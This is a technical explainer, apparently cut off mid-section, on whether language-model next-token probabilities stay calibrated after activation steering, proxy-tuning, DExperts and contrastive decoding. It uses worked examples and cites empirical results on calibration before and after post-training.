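# Calibration of next-token probabilities after activation steering and logit arithmetic

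## Next-token probabilities, calibration, and changing a model without retraining it

A large language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To produce a sentence, software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Retraining is slow and expensive, so researchers have developed ways to change a model's output while it runs, without changing its weights. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Logit arithmetic adds and subtracts the output scores, or logits, of several models. Researchers often use these methods to make text less toxic or answers more truthful.

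Either way, the result is a set of next-token probabilities that nobody trained the model to produce. They are still positive and add up to one. It is harder to tell whether answers given a probability of 0.7 are right about seven times in ten, either before or after the change.

### Logits, softmax and entropy

The last layer of a model outputs one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

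p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding five to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the tokens in the same order but changes the probabilities to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

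Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(i) log p(i), measures how spread out a distribution is. Low entropy means most of the probability is on a few tokens. Entropy is in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The distribution in the example has an entropy of 1.20 bits, compared with a maximum of 1.58 bits for three equally likely tokens. Doubling the logits reduces the entropy to 0.64 bits.

Cross-entropy and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence both compare two distributions. The cross-entropy H(p, q) = −Σ p(i) log q(i) is the average number of bits needed to encode draws from p with a code designed for q. The KL divergence is the average number of extra bits needed because the code was designed for q instead of p. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives the identity H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q). If p is the original three-token distribution and q is the one with doubled logits,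 the KL divergence is 0.23 bits and the cross-entropy is 1.43 bits. KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and swapping p and q generally changes its value.

Cross-entropy is also the loss developers minimise in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

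### The two interventions

Between input and output, a model passes its representation of the text through a stack of layers. At each position that representation is a long list of numbers, the activation h. Steering replaces it at a chosen layer:

h → h + αv

Here v is a fixed vector, often computed from the difference between activations on contrasting examples, and α is the steering strength. Every later layer processes the shifted activation, so the same v can change the final logits differently in different contexts.

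Logit arithmetic leaves the inside of each model alone and combines the outputs:

z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Each zₖ is a full set of logits, from a separate model or from the same model given a different prompt, and the weights can be negative. For example, contrastive decoding subtracts a weaker model's logits from a stronger model's, and classifier-free guidance contrasts a model's logits with and without the prompt. Softmax then converts the combined logits into probabilities.

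Any finite α and any finite weights give a valid probability distribution. The arithmetic does not compare that distribution with real text or correct answers, so its validity is not evidence of its quality.

### Calibration and fidelity are different standards

A predictor is calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with probability p, a fraction p turn out correct. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) writes this as P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p, where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and f(X) is the probability the predictor gave that answer. The definition concerns groups of predictions. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model that always has confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, though nobody can tell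 in advance which of its answers are right.

A language model's calibration is easy to test with multiple-choice questions, because the next token is the answer letter and its probability serves as the model's confidence. Free text is harder because the model splits its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

Fidelity is how close the modified model stays to the original. Researchers usually measure it with the KL divergence between the next-token distributions before and after an intervention, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

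A model can have a low KL divergence from the original model without being well calibrated, and it can be well calibrated without having a low KL divergence. A perfect copy of an overconfident model has a KL divergence of zero from it and is exactly as overconfident. Correcting the overconfidence means changing the model's probabilities, which raises the KL divergence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a uniform distribution over all strings passes a basic calibration test with no knowledge of the language, yet this distribution is very far from a trained model. A tiny KL divergence does limit how much calibration can have changed, since the probabilities themselves have hardly changed. With a moderate KL divergence, calibration may or may not have changed much.

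Pretraining fits a model to text, which contains mistakes, so the model may not be calibrated against the world. If seven in ten documents repeat a misconception, a model that gives it a probability of 0.7 predicts the documents well but overestimates the chance that the claim is true. Question-answering experiments test calibration against the facts.

### Measuring calibration

The usual picture is the reliability diagram. An evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, then plots the accuracy in each bin against the average confidence there. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal and an overconfident one below it. Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the picture to one number:

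ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where Bₘ is the set of predictions in bin m and N the number of predictions overall. Take 100 questions. On 60 of them a model has confidence 0.9 and gets 80% right. On the other 40 it has confidence 0.5 and gets 45% right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, so confidence misses accuracy by eight percentage points on average. Here the error is all overconfidence, which the single number would not reveal.

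A second model could get the same 66 answers right but assign a confidence of 0.66 to all 100. All its predictions would fall into one bin, where accuracy equals confidence, so its ECE would be zero. Mbacke and colleagues note that, in general, a constant prediction equal to the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Similarly, on a four-option test where the evaluator counts the probabilities of all four letters, a model that gives each letter 0.25 has an ECE of zero and chance accuracy. An intervention that flattened a model's probabilities far enough could therefore improve its ECE while ruining the model, which is why calibration should be read alongside accuracy.

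The Brier score is harder to game. It is the mean of (p − y)² over all predictions, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The original model in the example scores 0.202 and the constant predictor 0.224. If the original model had reported its true accuracies in the two groups, 0.80 and 0.45, it would have scored 0.195, so miscalibration accounts for only 0.007 of its score. Most of the rest reflects how hard the questions were for the model. The Brier score and cross-entropy are both proper scoring rules, meaning that predicting the true frequencies minimises their expected value.

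### Why pretraining tends to produce calibration

Nobody asks for calibration during pretraining. It tends to appear anyway, and the usual explanation starts from the loss.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the intuition with a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. If these are yes/no questions, the average loss is 1.004 bits per question. Lowering the logit of the model's favoured answer by 0.44 on every question would reduce its confidence to 60% and the average loss to 0.971 bits. A large network should be able to learn such a simple correction, so training to reduce the loss should already have produced it. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in its top answers exactly when it is impossible to lower the loss by adding to the top answer's log-probability an amount that depends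 only on the model's confidence in that answer.

Kalai and colleagues give a shorter argument. They take the set A of strings to which the model assigns a probability above some threshold, multiply each string's probability by a factor s, and renormalise the whole distribution. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to s at s = 1 is the probability the model puts on A minus the share of real text that falls in A. If the two differ, some small rescaling would lower the loss, so training has not reached a local minimum. They acknowledge that checking one threshold is a weaker test than ECE. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) had already proved that, for proper losses in general, a predictor is close to calibrated if no well-behaved post-processing of its predictions reduces the loss much, and that the converse also holds.

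All of this assumes that training picks up the easy gains. Nakkiran and colleagues call this assumption plausible, since it requires much less than a globally optimal model, but they do not prove it. Even where it holds, the guarantee is narrow, because good single-token probabilities can still compound into a poor distribution over whole passages. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) studied models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that the entropy of their generated text does not match their loss on human text. Errors accumulate as a generation gets longer, at a similar rate in large and small models.

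The explanation also applies only up to the end of training. After someone adds αv or mixes in another model's logits, no further optimisation step removes the easy reductions in loss. The new probabilities may still be right, but the explanation no longer gives a reason to trust them. The equivalence is relevant to logit arithmetic, because its corrections are also additions to log-probabilities before the softmax. On a calibrated model, an addition that depends only on existing confidence in the top answer cannot lower the loss. Adding another model's logits might, since they can carry information the first model lacks.

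### Base models in practice

The early evidence fits the theory fairly well. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice collections including BIG Bench and MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. The largest models were well calibrated when the prompt listed the options with letters, and calibration improved with size and with worked examples in the prompt. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration, even in the largest model.

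Nakkiran and colleagues extended the test to open-ended answers. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 experiments on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models (those with pretraining only) were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters. When base models reasoned step by step before answering mathematics questions, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up too small a share of the responses.

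### What preference training changes

Most people use assistants, which developers make from base models through post-training. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, using the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. Preference training comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model learns to produce answers that score well with a reward model built from human judgements. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Many developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answer. None of the objectives used after supervised fine-tuning is a proper scoring rule, so the argument from easy gains does not apply to them.

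In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues reported that their RLHF-trained model looked badly miscalibrated on three evaluations, but that dividing all its logits by 2.5 largely fixed this. OpenAI's calibration histograms for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that its calibration clearly worsened after reinforcement learning.

The most direct recent measurement is in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026). They ran MMLU on base and instruction-tuned (post-trained) versions of six open-weight models and measured confidence from the probabilities of the four answer letters. The figures below for the tuned models use their normal chat format.

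| Model | Base accuracy | Base ECE | Tuned accuracy | Tuned ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.066 | 69.1% | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 0.057 | 79.3% | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 0.043 | 73.0% | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 0.040 | 83.2% | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 0.062 | 58.1% | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 0.103 | 74.5% | 0.245 |

Accuracy rises and calibration gets worse in every row, with mean ECE going from 0.06 to 0.22. Brier scores also worsen, so the extra correct answers do not make up for the overconfidence. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran the tuned models without the chat format, 13.1 points of the 15.8-point rise in ECE remained, so most of the rise comes from post-training itself. These ECE values are not comparable with those of Kadavath and colleagues, who computed ECE on the top answer only and used bins with equal numbers of predictions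 instead of equal widths.

It is less settled which stage of post-training harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised versions were better calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same pattern for Qwen3-4B trained on identical data, where supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence and both DPO and reinforcement learning degraded it. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, improved accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did, but the model stayed overconfident. The paper's explanation is that the reasoning traces available for reinforcement already end in near-certain answers, so there are no better-calibrated ones to reward.

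Two other papers found undesirable changes after supervised fine-tuning. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracked a Llama 3.1 8B lineage through its training stages and found that supervised fine-tuning alone raised the rate of confident hallucinations from 0.28% to 1.16%. First-token probabilities grew sharper at each later stage. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured how far a model's samples fall from a distribution named in the prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the OLMo-2 family, the distance was 0.236 in the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. Neither the hallucination rate nor this distance measures calibration error, and a model can make more confident errors while its average confidence still matches its average accuracy. The results therefore may not conflict with findings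 that supervised fine-tuning preserves calibration, but they suggest that this claim is too broad to rely on.

There is less evidence for the large commercial models, and most of it concerns the confidence they state in generated text rather than their next-token probabilities. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, among them GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, to state their confidence as a number. Average stated confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%, with overconfidence concentrated on the hard tests and underconfidence on easy ones. For GPT-4o and two Llama models, they also found that token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because a model that has just written "the answer should be C" in its reasoning will put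 almost all its probability on C.

Developers mostly do not publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Anyone who steers an instruction-tuned model or mixes its logits therefore has to measure the unmodified model's calibration first. Its probabilities are probably already too sharp, so an intervention that flattens them could lower the ECE without adding any information about which answers are right.

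## The view that reweighted probabilities keep their meaning

Adding logits multiplies probabilities, because a logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant that softmax removes. Bayes' rule also multiplies probabilities and renormalises, so one defence of logit arithmetic treats the result as a belief updated on new evidence. Another defence, which extends to activation steering, treats the result as the best compromise between a goal and staying close to the original model. A third interprets contrastive decoding as a forecast of what a far larger model would output. The papers behind these defences mostly report task scores, toxicity ratings and KL divergences, which test calibration only indirectly.

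### Reweighting as Bayes' rule

Suppose a model gives the next token x the probability P(x), and someone wants text with an attribute a, such as politeness. Bayes' rule gives the probability of x in polite text:

P(x | a) = P(x) × P(a | x) / P(a)

The factor P(a | x) / P(a) equals P(x | a) / P(x), the token's probability in polite text divided by its probability in text generally. A small expert model trained on polite text can supply the numerator, and a small anti-expert model trained on general text can supply the denominator. If their ratio is also right for the large model, multiplying the large model's probability by the expert's and dividing by the anti-expert's gives an exact update for that token. In logits, the rule is z + z⁺ − z⁻, where z is the large model's logit, z⁺ the expert's and z⁻ the anti-expert's.

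Proxy-tuning uses this rule. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) tried to make large base models behave like chat models without training them. They took the logits of Llama 2 base models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, added those of the 7-billion-parameter chat model and subtracted those of the 7-billion-parameter base model. Averaged over five evaluations, this closed 91% of the gap between the 13B base model and its own chat version, and 88% of the gap at 70B. On TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions, 92.3% of the proxy-tuned 70B model's open-ended answers were true, compared with 85.8% for the directly tuned model. Liu and colleagues suggest that leaving the weights unchanged may preserve knowledge that direct tuning damages. The proxy-tuned model did worse on arithmetic, scoring 32.0% against the directly tuned model's 51.8%. *Sampling from Your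 Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) applied the method to newer models, using a pair of 1B OLMo 2 models to adjust Llama 3.1 8B, and the result beat both the 8B base model and the small tuned expert.

In worked arithmetic, proxy-tuning raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left-hand side of equations, where the model sets up the reasoning, and by 0.056 on the right-hand side, where only one result is correct. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the method changes reasoning and style more than factual content, although it also raised probabilities on the right-hand side.

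Even a perfect update of this kind carries over the expert's errors. The ratio between a chat model's probabilities and its base version's reflects all the effects of preference training, including the overconfidence that usually comes with it. Applying that ratio to a large model would probably make the large model overconfident too.

### When the weight is not 1

The formula behind proxy-tuning comes from an earlier method. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, multiplied the difference between expert and anti-expert by a weight w:

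P̃(x) ∝ P(x) × (P⁺(x) / P⁻(x))ʷ

In the DExperts paper, Liu et al. fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic comments and another on toxic ones, then used the pair to adjust GPT-2 Large with a weight of w = 2.0. They generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 0.520 to 0.128, and the variety of word sequences stayed about the same. They measured fluency by perplexity under a larger GPT-2 model (lower is better), which rose from 25.5 to 32.4. To make text more positive or negative, they used weights of 3.2 and −3.2. They chose these values based on the trade-off between control and fluency.

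Neither choice is a Bayesian update. Suppose a model gives two possible next words, A and B, a probability of 0.5 each. If 90% of continuations through A and 60% of those through B are non-toxic, the exact probability of A in non-toxic text is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. The table shows the result with a perfect non-toxic expert and different choices of anti-expert and weight.

| Anti-expert models | w | Probability of A |
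|---|---|---|
| General text | 1 | 0.600 |
| General text | 2 | 0.692 |
| Toxic text | 1 | 0.857 |
| Toxic text | 2 | 0.973 |

A weight of 2 counts one piece of evidence as two independent pieces that agree. Using toxic text as the anti-expert adds a separate distortion, because the ratio then tracks the odds of being non-toxic instead of the probability. The odds are 9 to 1 for A and 1.5 to 1 for B, a sixfold difference, although the probabilities differ only by a factor of 1.5. Together, the two choices turn a mild preference for A into near certainty.

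Liu and colleagues described their 2021 method as a product of experts, in which a token gets a high probability only if the base model and the expert both give it one and the anti-expert does not. They did not present the method as Bayesian, and they contrasted it with GeDi and FUDGE, which use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability of an attribute. In *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023) object that the Bayesian interpretation no longer holds once a weight appears as an exponent. When the proxy-tuning team varied the weight from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA, truthfulness kept rising and informativeness peaked at 0.4, so neither measure was best at w = 1.

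### Reweighting as an optimum

A defender can accept all this and reply that the weight sets a price, with no claim about evidence. Let π be the original model's distribution over whole texts y, and let R(y) be a reward, a score for how good a text is. The task is to choose a new distribution q that earns a high average reward without moving far from π:

maximise E_q[R(y)] − λ KL(q ‖ π)

The number λ sets the cost of moving. The solution is the original distribution tilted by the reward:

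q*(y) = π(y) exp(R(y)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange to get R(y) = λ log(q*(y)/π(y)) + λ log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels π and leaves

E_q[R(y)] − λ KL(q ‖ π) = λ log Z − λ KL(q ‖ q*)

Z does not depend on q, so the best q makes the last KL divergence zero, which means q = q*.

At this optimum, two texts that receive the same reward keep the same ratio of probabilities as before the change, which supports the view that probabilities keep their meaning. An ideal intervention on politeness would therefore preserve the odds between two equally polite answers, even if one is correct and the other incorrect.

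The argument applies to logit arithmetic because any tuned model can supply a reward. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, point out that a tuned model is always the optimum for some reward, namely the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the base model's. Adding the small models' log-ratio to a large base model therefore estimates what the large model would become under the same reward. Mitchell and colleagues arrived at the proxy-tuning formula independently and stress that it needs no extra scaling weight.

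The optimisation reading can also include a weight. For whole texts, raising the ratio to the power w is the same as dividing λ by w. Dekoninck and colleagues prove a related result for single tokens. The distribution P that minimises a weighted sum of divergences, Σ wₖ KL(P ‖ Qₖ), is the softmax of the weighted average of the log-probabilities log Qₖ. Weights of 1 for the base model, w for the expert and −w for the anti-expert give the DExperts formula.

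However, the probabilities now depend on a preference. Take two answers with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, where only the second earns a reward of 1. Its new probability is 0.41 with λ = 2, 0.54 with λ = 1, and 0.76 with λ = 0.5. Each result is optimal for its own λ, though nothing about the world has changed. The Bayesian update is the special case where R(y)/λ is the log-likelihood of some real evidence. Outside that case, "optimal" means the best compromise for someone who accepts that reward and that λ, and there is no reason to expect 76% of such answers to be right.

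Experiments can test whether the arithmetic produces the intended distribution. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) trained several experts from one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, using a different reward for each. When a new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, the optimum is exactly the product of the original model and the experts raised to the matching powers. They built that product token by token and compared it with a model they trained on the new reward. With experts trained by GRPO, the product was closer to the trained model than the original was for all 32 combined rewards, with a median KL divergence 24% as large. It was also closer for all 11 combinations of learned reward models.

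With DPO experts, the product was closer in only 13 of 32 cases and its median divergence was 105% of the original's, though it still achieved about the right reward. For both the GRPO and DPO sets, Hamidieh and colleagues had to increase the strength of the combined change, because a strength of 1 produced too small a change to match the trained models. The training recipes for both sets had discarded the scale of the reward, so λ no longer meant the same thing for every expert.

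### What steering can reach

Activation steering can change the logits in fewer ways than logit arithmetic can. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a vector u to the activation just before the final layer, whose weight matrix W turns activations into logits. This changes the logits by Wu. An activation has a few thousand numbers and the vocabulary usually has many more tokens, so most patterns of logit changes are impossible, and in general no choice of vectors produces q*. For example, if two tokens have nearly the same weights in W, their logits change by nearly the same amount, even if only one of them leads to rewarded text.

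The derivation above still gives steering a target, q*. The objective equals a constant minus λ KL(q ‖ q*), so maximising it over the distributions that steering can reach means finding the one closest to q* in that divergence. Entesari and colleagues search for it by adjusting a separate vector at each position, using a local approximation to the KL penalty. Even the closest reachable distribution may not preserve the original odds between equally rewarded texts.

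This defence applies only to vectors optimised in this way. Computing a vector from contrasting examples and multiplying it by a hand-picked α involves no reward or KL term. The result may be close to a good compromise, but the theory gives no reason to expect this.

### Whole texts and single tokens

The exact results for rewards apply to whole texts, but software samples one token at a time. Reweighting and renormalising at every token generally gives a different distribution from reweighting complete texts and renormalising once.

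In a hypothetical example, a large base model completes "The soup is" with "really" or "hot", each with probability 0.5. After "really", it gives "good" and "awful" 0.5 each, and after "hot" the sentence ends. The ratio for each word is its probability under a small expert model tuned towards positive text, divided by its probability under the untuned version of that model. The two small models assign the same probabilities to the first word, so the ratios for "really" and "hot" are both 1. After "really", the expert gives "good" 0.8 and "awful" 0.2, while the untuned model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, so the ratios are 4 and 0.25.

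| Text | Base | Whole-text reweighting | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| really good | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| really awful | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| hot | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

For whole texts, the unnormalised weights are 0.25 × 4 = 1, 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5625. Under token-by-token reweighting, "really" stays at 0.5 because its ratio is 1. The weights after "really" add up to 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 2.125. Renormalising divides by this total, which removes the information that "really" leads to well-rewarded text more often than "hot" does.

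The small models agreed on the first word because, under the small untuned model, "really" leads to "good" only 20% of the time. Under the large model, the chance is 50%, so the probability of "really" should be higher than the small models' ratio makes it. If the large model's probabilities had also been 0.2 and 0.8, the weights after "really" would have added up to 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1, and the two methods would have agreed. The discrepancy therefore appears even with weight 1 and a true likelihood ratio, whenever the large model's forecasts differ from the small untuned model's. They usually will, because proxy-tuning is meant to take advantage of a better large model. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their sampler replaces the whole-text normaliser, which nobody can compute, with one for each step.

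The gap can be large in practice. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) multiplied GPT-2's probabilities under two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", to find people who are both. They scored 200 completions with the whole-text product and with the token-by-token product. The token-by-token product put too much probability on "a great guy." and too little on "Carl Sagan.", relative to the whole-text product, because generic opening words are likely under both prompts. They also scored the completions under a single prompt that explicitly asked for a physicist and author. The whole-text scores correlated with these scores at 0.958, and the token-by-token scores at 0.090, which was not statistically significant.

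Sequential Monte Carlo reduces the error. It extends many partial texts in parallel, weights each one to correct for renormalising, and periodically copies the heavily weighted ones and drops the rest. As the number of partial texts grows, the result converges to the whole-text distribution. Chan and colleagues found that for products of models, accuracy was mostly higher when the approximation was closer.

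Other results suggest that the correction is not always worth making. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026), which multiplies answer probabilities across several reasoning traces, used a similar correction as a check but kept the token-level method, which takes less compute. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) studied methods such as top-k sampling, which discards unlikely tokens and renormalises at each step, and found that normalising over whole texts instead made the output more repetitive and less coherent. However, a distribution can produce better text even when it is further from the one the theory describes.

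The two methods give identical probabilities, and therefore identical calibration, on multiple-choice questions answered with a single letter, because there is only one step. Errors can build up when the model writes out reasoning or a long answer first.

### Contrastive decoding as a forecast of a larger model

The remaining defence applies to contrastive decoding with a large expert and a much smaller weak model, called the amateur. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, write the method as

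z = z_expert − (1/T) z_amateur

where T is a temperature applied to the amateur. Their theorem assumes that T is greater than 1 and that each token's logit changes in a straight line as the logarithm of model size increases. The line through the amateur and the expert then continues to a hypothetical larger model, and contrastive decoding gives that model's logits multiplied by 1 − 1/T. Its size follows from

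log s_huge = log s_expert + (log s_expert − log s_amateur) / (T − 1)

For an expert with 6.9 billion parameters and an amateur with 70 million, T = 4 corresponds to a model with about 32 billion parameters, and T = 2 corresponds to one with about 680 billion.

The factor 1 − 1/T changes the probabilities but not the ranking of the tokens. At T = 2 it halves the logits, so if the hypothetical model's logits were 2, 1 and 0, contrastive decoding would give the top token a probability of 0.506 instead of 0.665. Dividing the formula by the factor gives z_expert + β(z_expert − z_amateur), with β = 1/(T − 1), which is also commonly used. Under the theorem, of the two forms, only this one gives the hypothetical model's own probabilities.

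The theorem helps explain the advice to pair an expert with a much smaller amateur from the same model family. A larger size gap places the two models further apart on the line, and models from one family differ mainly in size. If the amateur was trained on different data, subtracting it would also reverse its biases. In an example from Chang and colleagues, the amateur mentions Biden more often than the expert does, so subtracting it would push the output towards Trump.

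It also predicts a failure that Chang and colleagues call "obvious blindness". In their example, both models give "Bees" the highest probability as the answer to a question about a flying animal, and only the expert also gives "Invertebrates" a substantial probability. Suppose the expert's logits for the two words are 10 and 9, and the amateur's are 9 and 5. With β = 1 the results are 11 and 13, so "Invertebrates" wins. "Bees" loses because the smaller amateur model's logit for it was already close to the expert's, which left little improvement to extend.

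Their remedy, asymptotic probability decoding (APD), extrapolates probabilities instead of logits and uses models of intermediate sizes. For each likely token, it fits a curve that levels off as models grow, p(s) = p∞ + a exp(−b(s − d)), where s is the logarithm of model size and p∞ is the probability in an infinitely large model. If a token's probability rises with size, APD fits the curve to one minus the probability. Fitting curves during generation would be slow, so Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the amateur until subtracting its logits produced roughly the extrapolated probabilities. The fine-tuning needed only a million lines of Wikipedia, and APD runs as fast as ordinary contrastive decoding.

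They tested it on question answering with Pythia models, measuring the perplexity of the correct answer, where lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability, so it depends on the probabilities themselves and not only on their order.

| Dataset | Pythia 6.9B | Contrastive decoding | APD | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 2.264 | 2.237 | 2.132 | 2.188 |
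| CommonsenseQA | 8.380 | 6.176 | 5.882 | 8.140 |
| QASC, with facts | 5.702 | 5.693 | 5.020 | 4.783 |
| QASC, question only | 8.127 | 7.741 | 7.766 | 7.612 |
| ARC | 4.433 | 4.375 | 4.310 | 4.058 |
| SocialIQA | 8.441 | 7.595 | 7.378 | 7.898 |

This is the best evidence for any of the defences, because a proper scoring rule improved on every dataset. APD beat contrastive decoding on five of the six tests and beat a real model nearly twice its size on three. On QASC, it beat contrastive decoding only when the prompt included the relevant facts, as the account of obvious blindness would predict, since the facts make the answer obvious.

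Part of APD's gain may come from a change in sharpness rather than from forecasting a larger model. Chang and colleagues chose the best T for each dataset but left the plain 6.9B model at its original temperature. On CommonsenseQA, APD cut perplexity by 30%, while accuracy rose only from 65.8% to 68.5%. A change in sharpness alone would also lower perplexity, without altering the ranking. Comparing APD with the plain model at its own fitted temperature would separate the two effects.

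The straight-line assumption is also doubtful. Chang and colleagues suspect that it often fails, since the best T varies by task, and contrastive decoding helped the OPT family much less than Pythia. They are unsure whether their own curve fits models after supervised fine-tuning or RLHF, and most deployed models have had both.

*EpiCoDe* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how errors change when the assumption fails. Suppose the expert's logits have a typical error of ε and the amateur's errors are twice as large. If the two models' errors are perfectly correlated, contrastive decoding with β = 0.5 halves the error to 0.5ε, because the subtraction cancels part of it. If they are independent, the error grows to 1.8ε. In the paper's experiments with fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek 7B and Qwen2 1.5B, contrastive decoding raised accuracy on legal questions by 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points but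 lowered it on mathematics by 0.4 and 0.3.

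## The view that logit mixing makes a model overconfident

Contrastive decoding reorders tokens and usually sharpens the expert's distribution. If the expert was calibrated, the extra confidence is justified only if accuracy also rises, which the arithmetic does not guarantee.

### How confidence changes with the weight

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, write the method as

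p_β(x) ∝ p_expert(x) × (p_expert(x) / p_amateur(x))^β

The combined logits are (1 + β)z_expert − βz_amateur. When β = 0, the expert's logits are unchanged. As β approaches infinity, all the probability moves to the token with the highest ratio of expert to amateur probability, even if the expert gave that token almost none. A plausibility cutoff normally removes such tokens first, but the derivation below omits it.

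Let r(x) = log(p_expert(x) / p_amateur(x)). The log-probability of a token after mixing is log p_expert(x) + βr(x) minus a normalising term, and its derivative with respect to β is r(x) − E_β[r], where E_β is the average under the mixed distribution. A token therefore gains probability when its log ratio is above average. Putting this into the definition of entropy gives

dH/dβ = −Σ p_β(x) (r(x) − E_β[r]) log p_β(x) = −Cov_β(r, log p_β)

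The covariance is positive when tokens with high ratios tend to be already likely. Contrast then moves probability towards the most likely tokens, and entropy falls. *Exploring More to Solve More* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result at zero guidance for text diffusion models, which fill in many tokens in parallel. The derivation only requires adding a score to the logits before the softmax, so it also covers DExperts and proxy-tuning, where r is the log ratio of expert to anti-expert.

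At β = 0 the derivative equals

Cov(log p_expert, log p_amateur) − Var(log p_expert)

with both terms computed under the expert. Entropy falls if, on average, a one-unit rise in the expert's log-probability goes with a rise of less than one unit in the amateur's. In that sense the amateur has to be flatter than the expert. Small models often are, because they have learned less about what comes next.

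### A three-token example

Suppose the expert and the amateur assign these probabilities to three tokens, and β = 1.

| Token | Expert | Amateur | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The unnormalised weights are 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which sum to 1.175. The top token is still A, so always picking the top token would produce the same output. Entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.66 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

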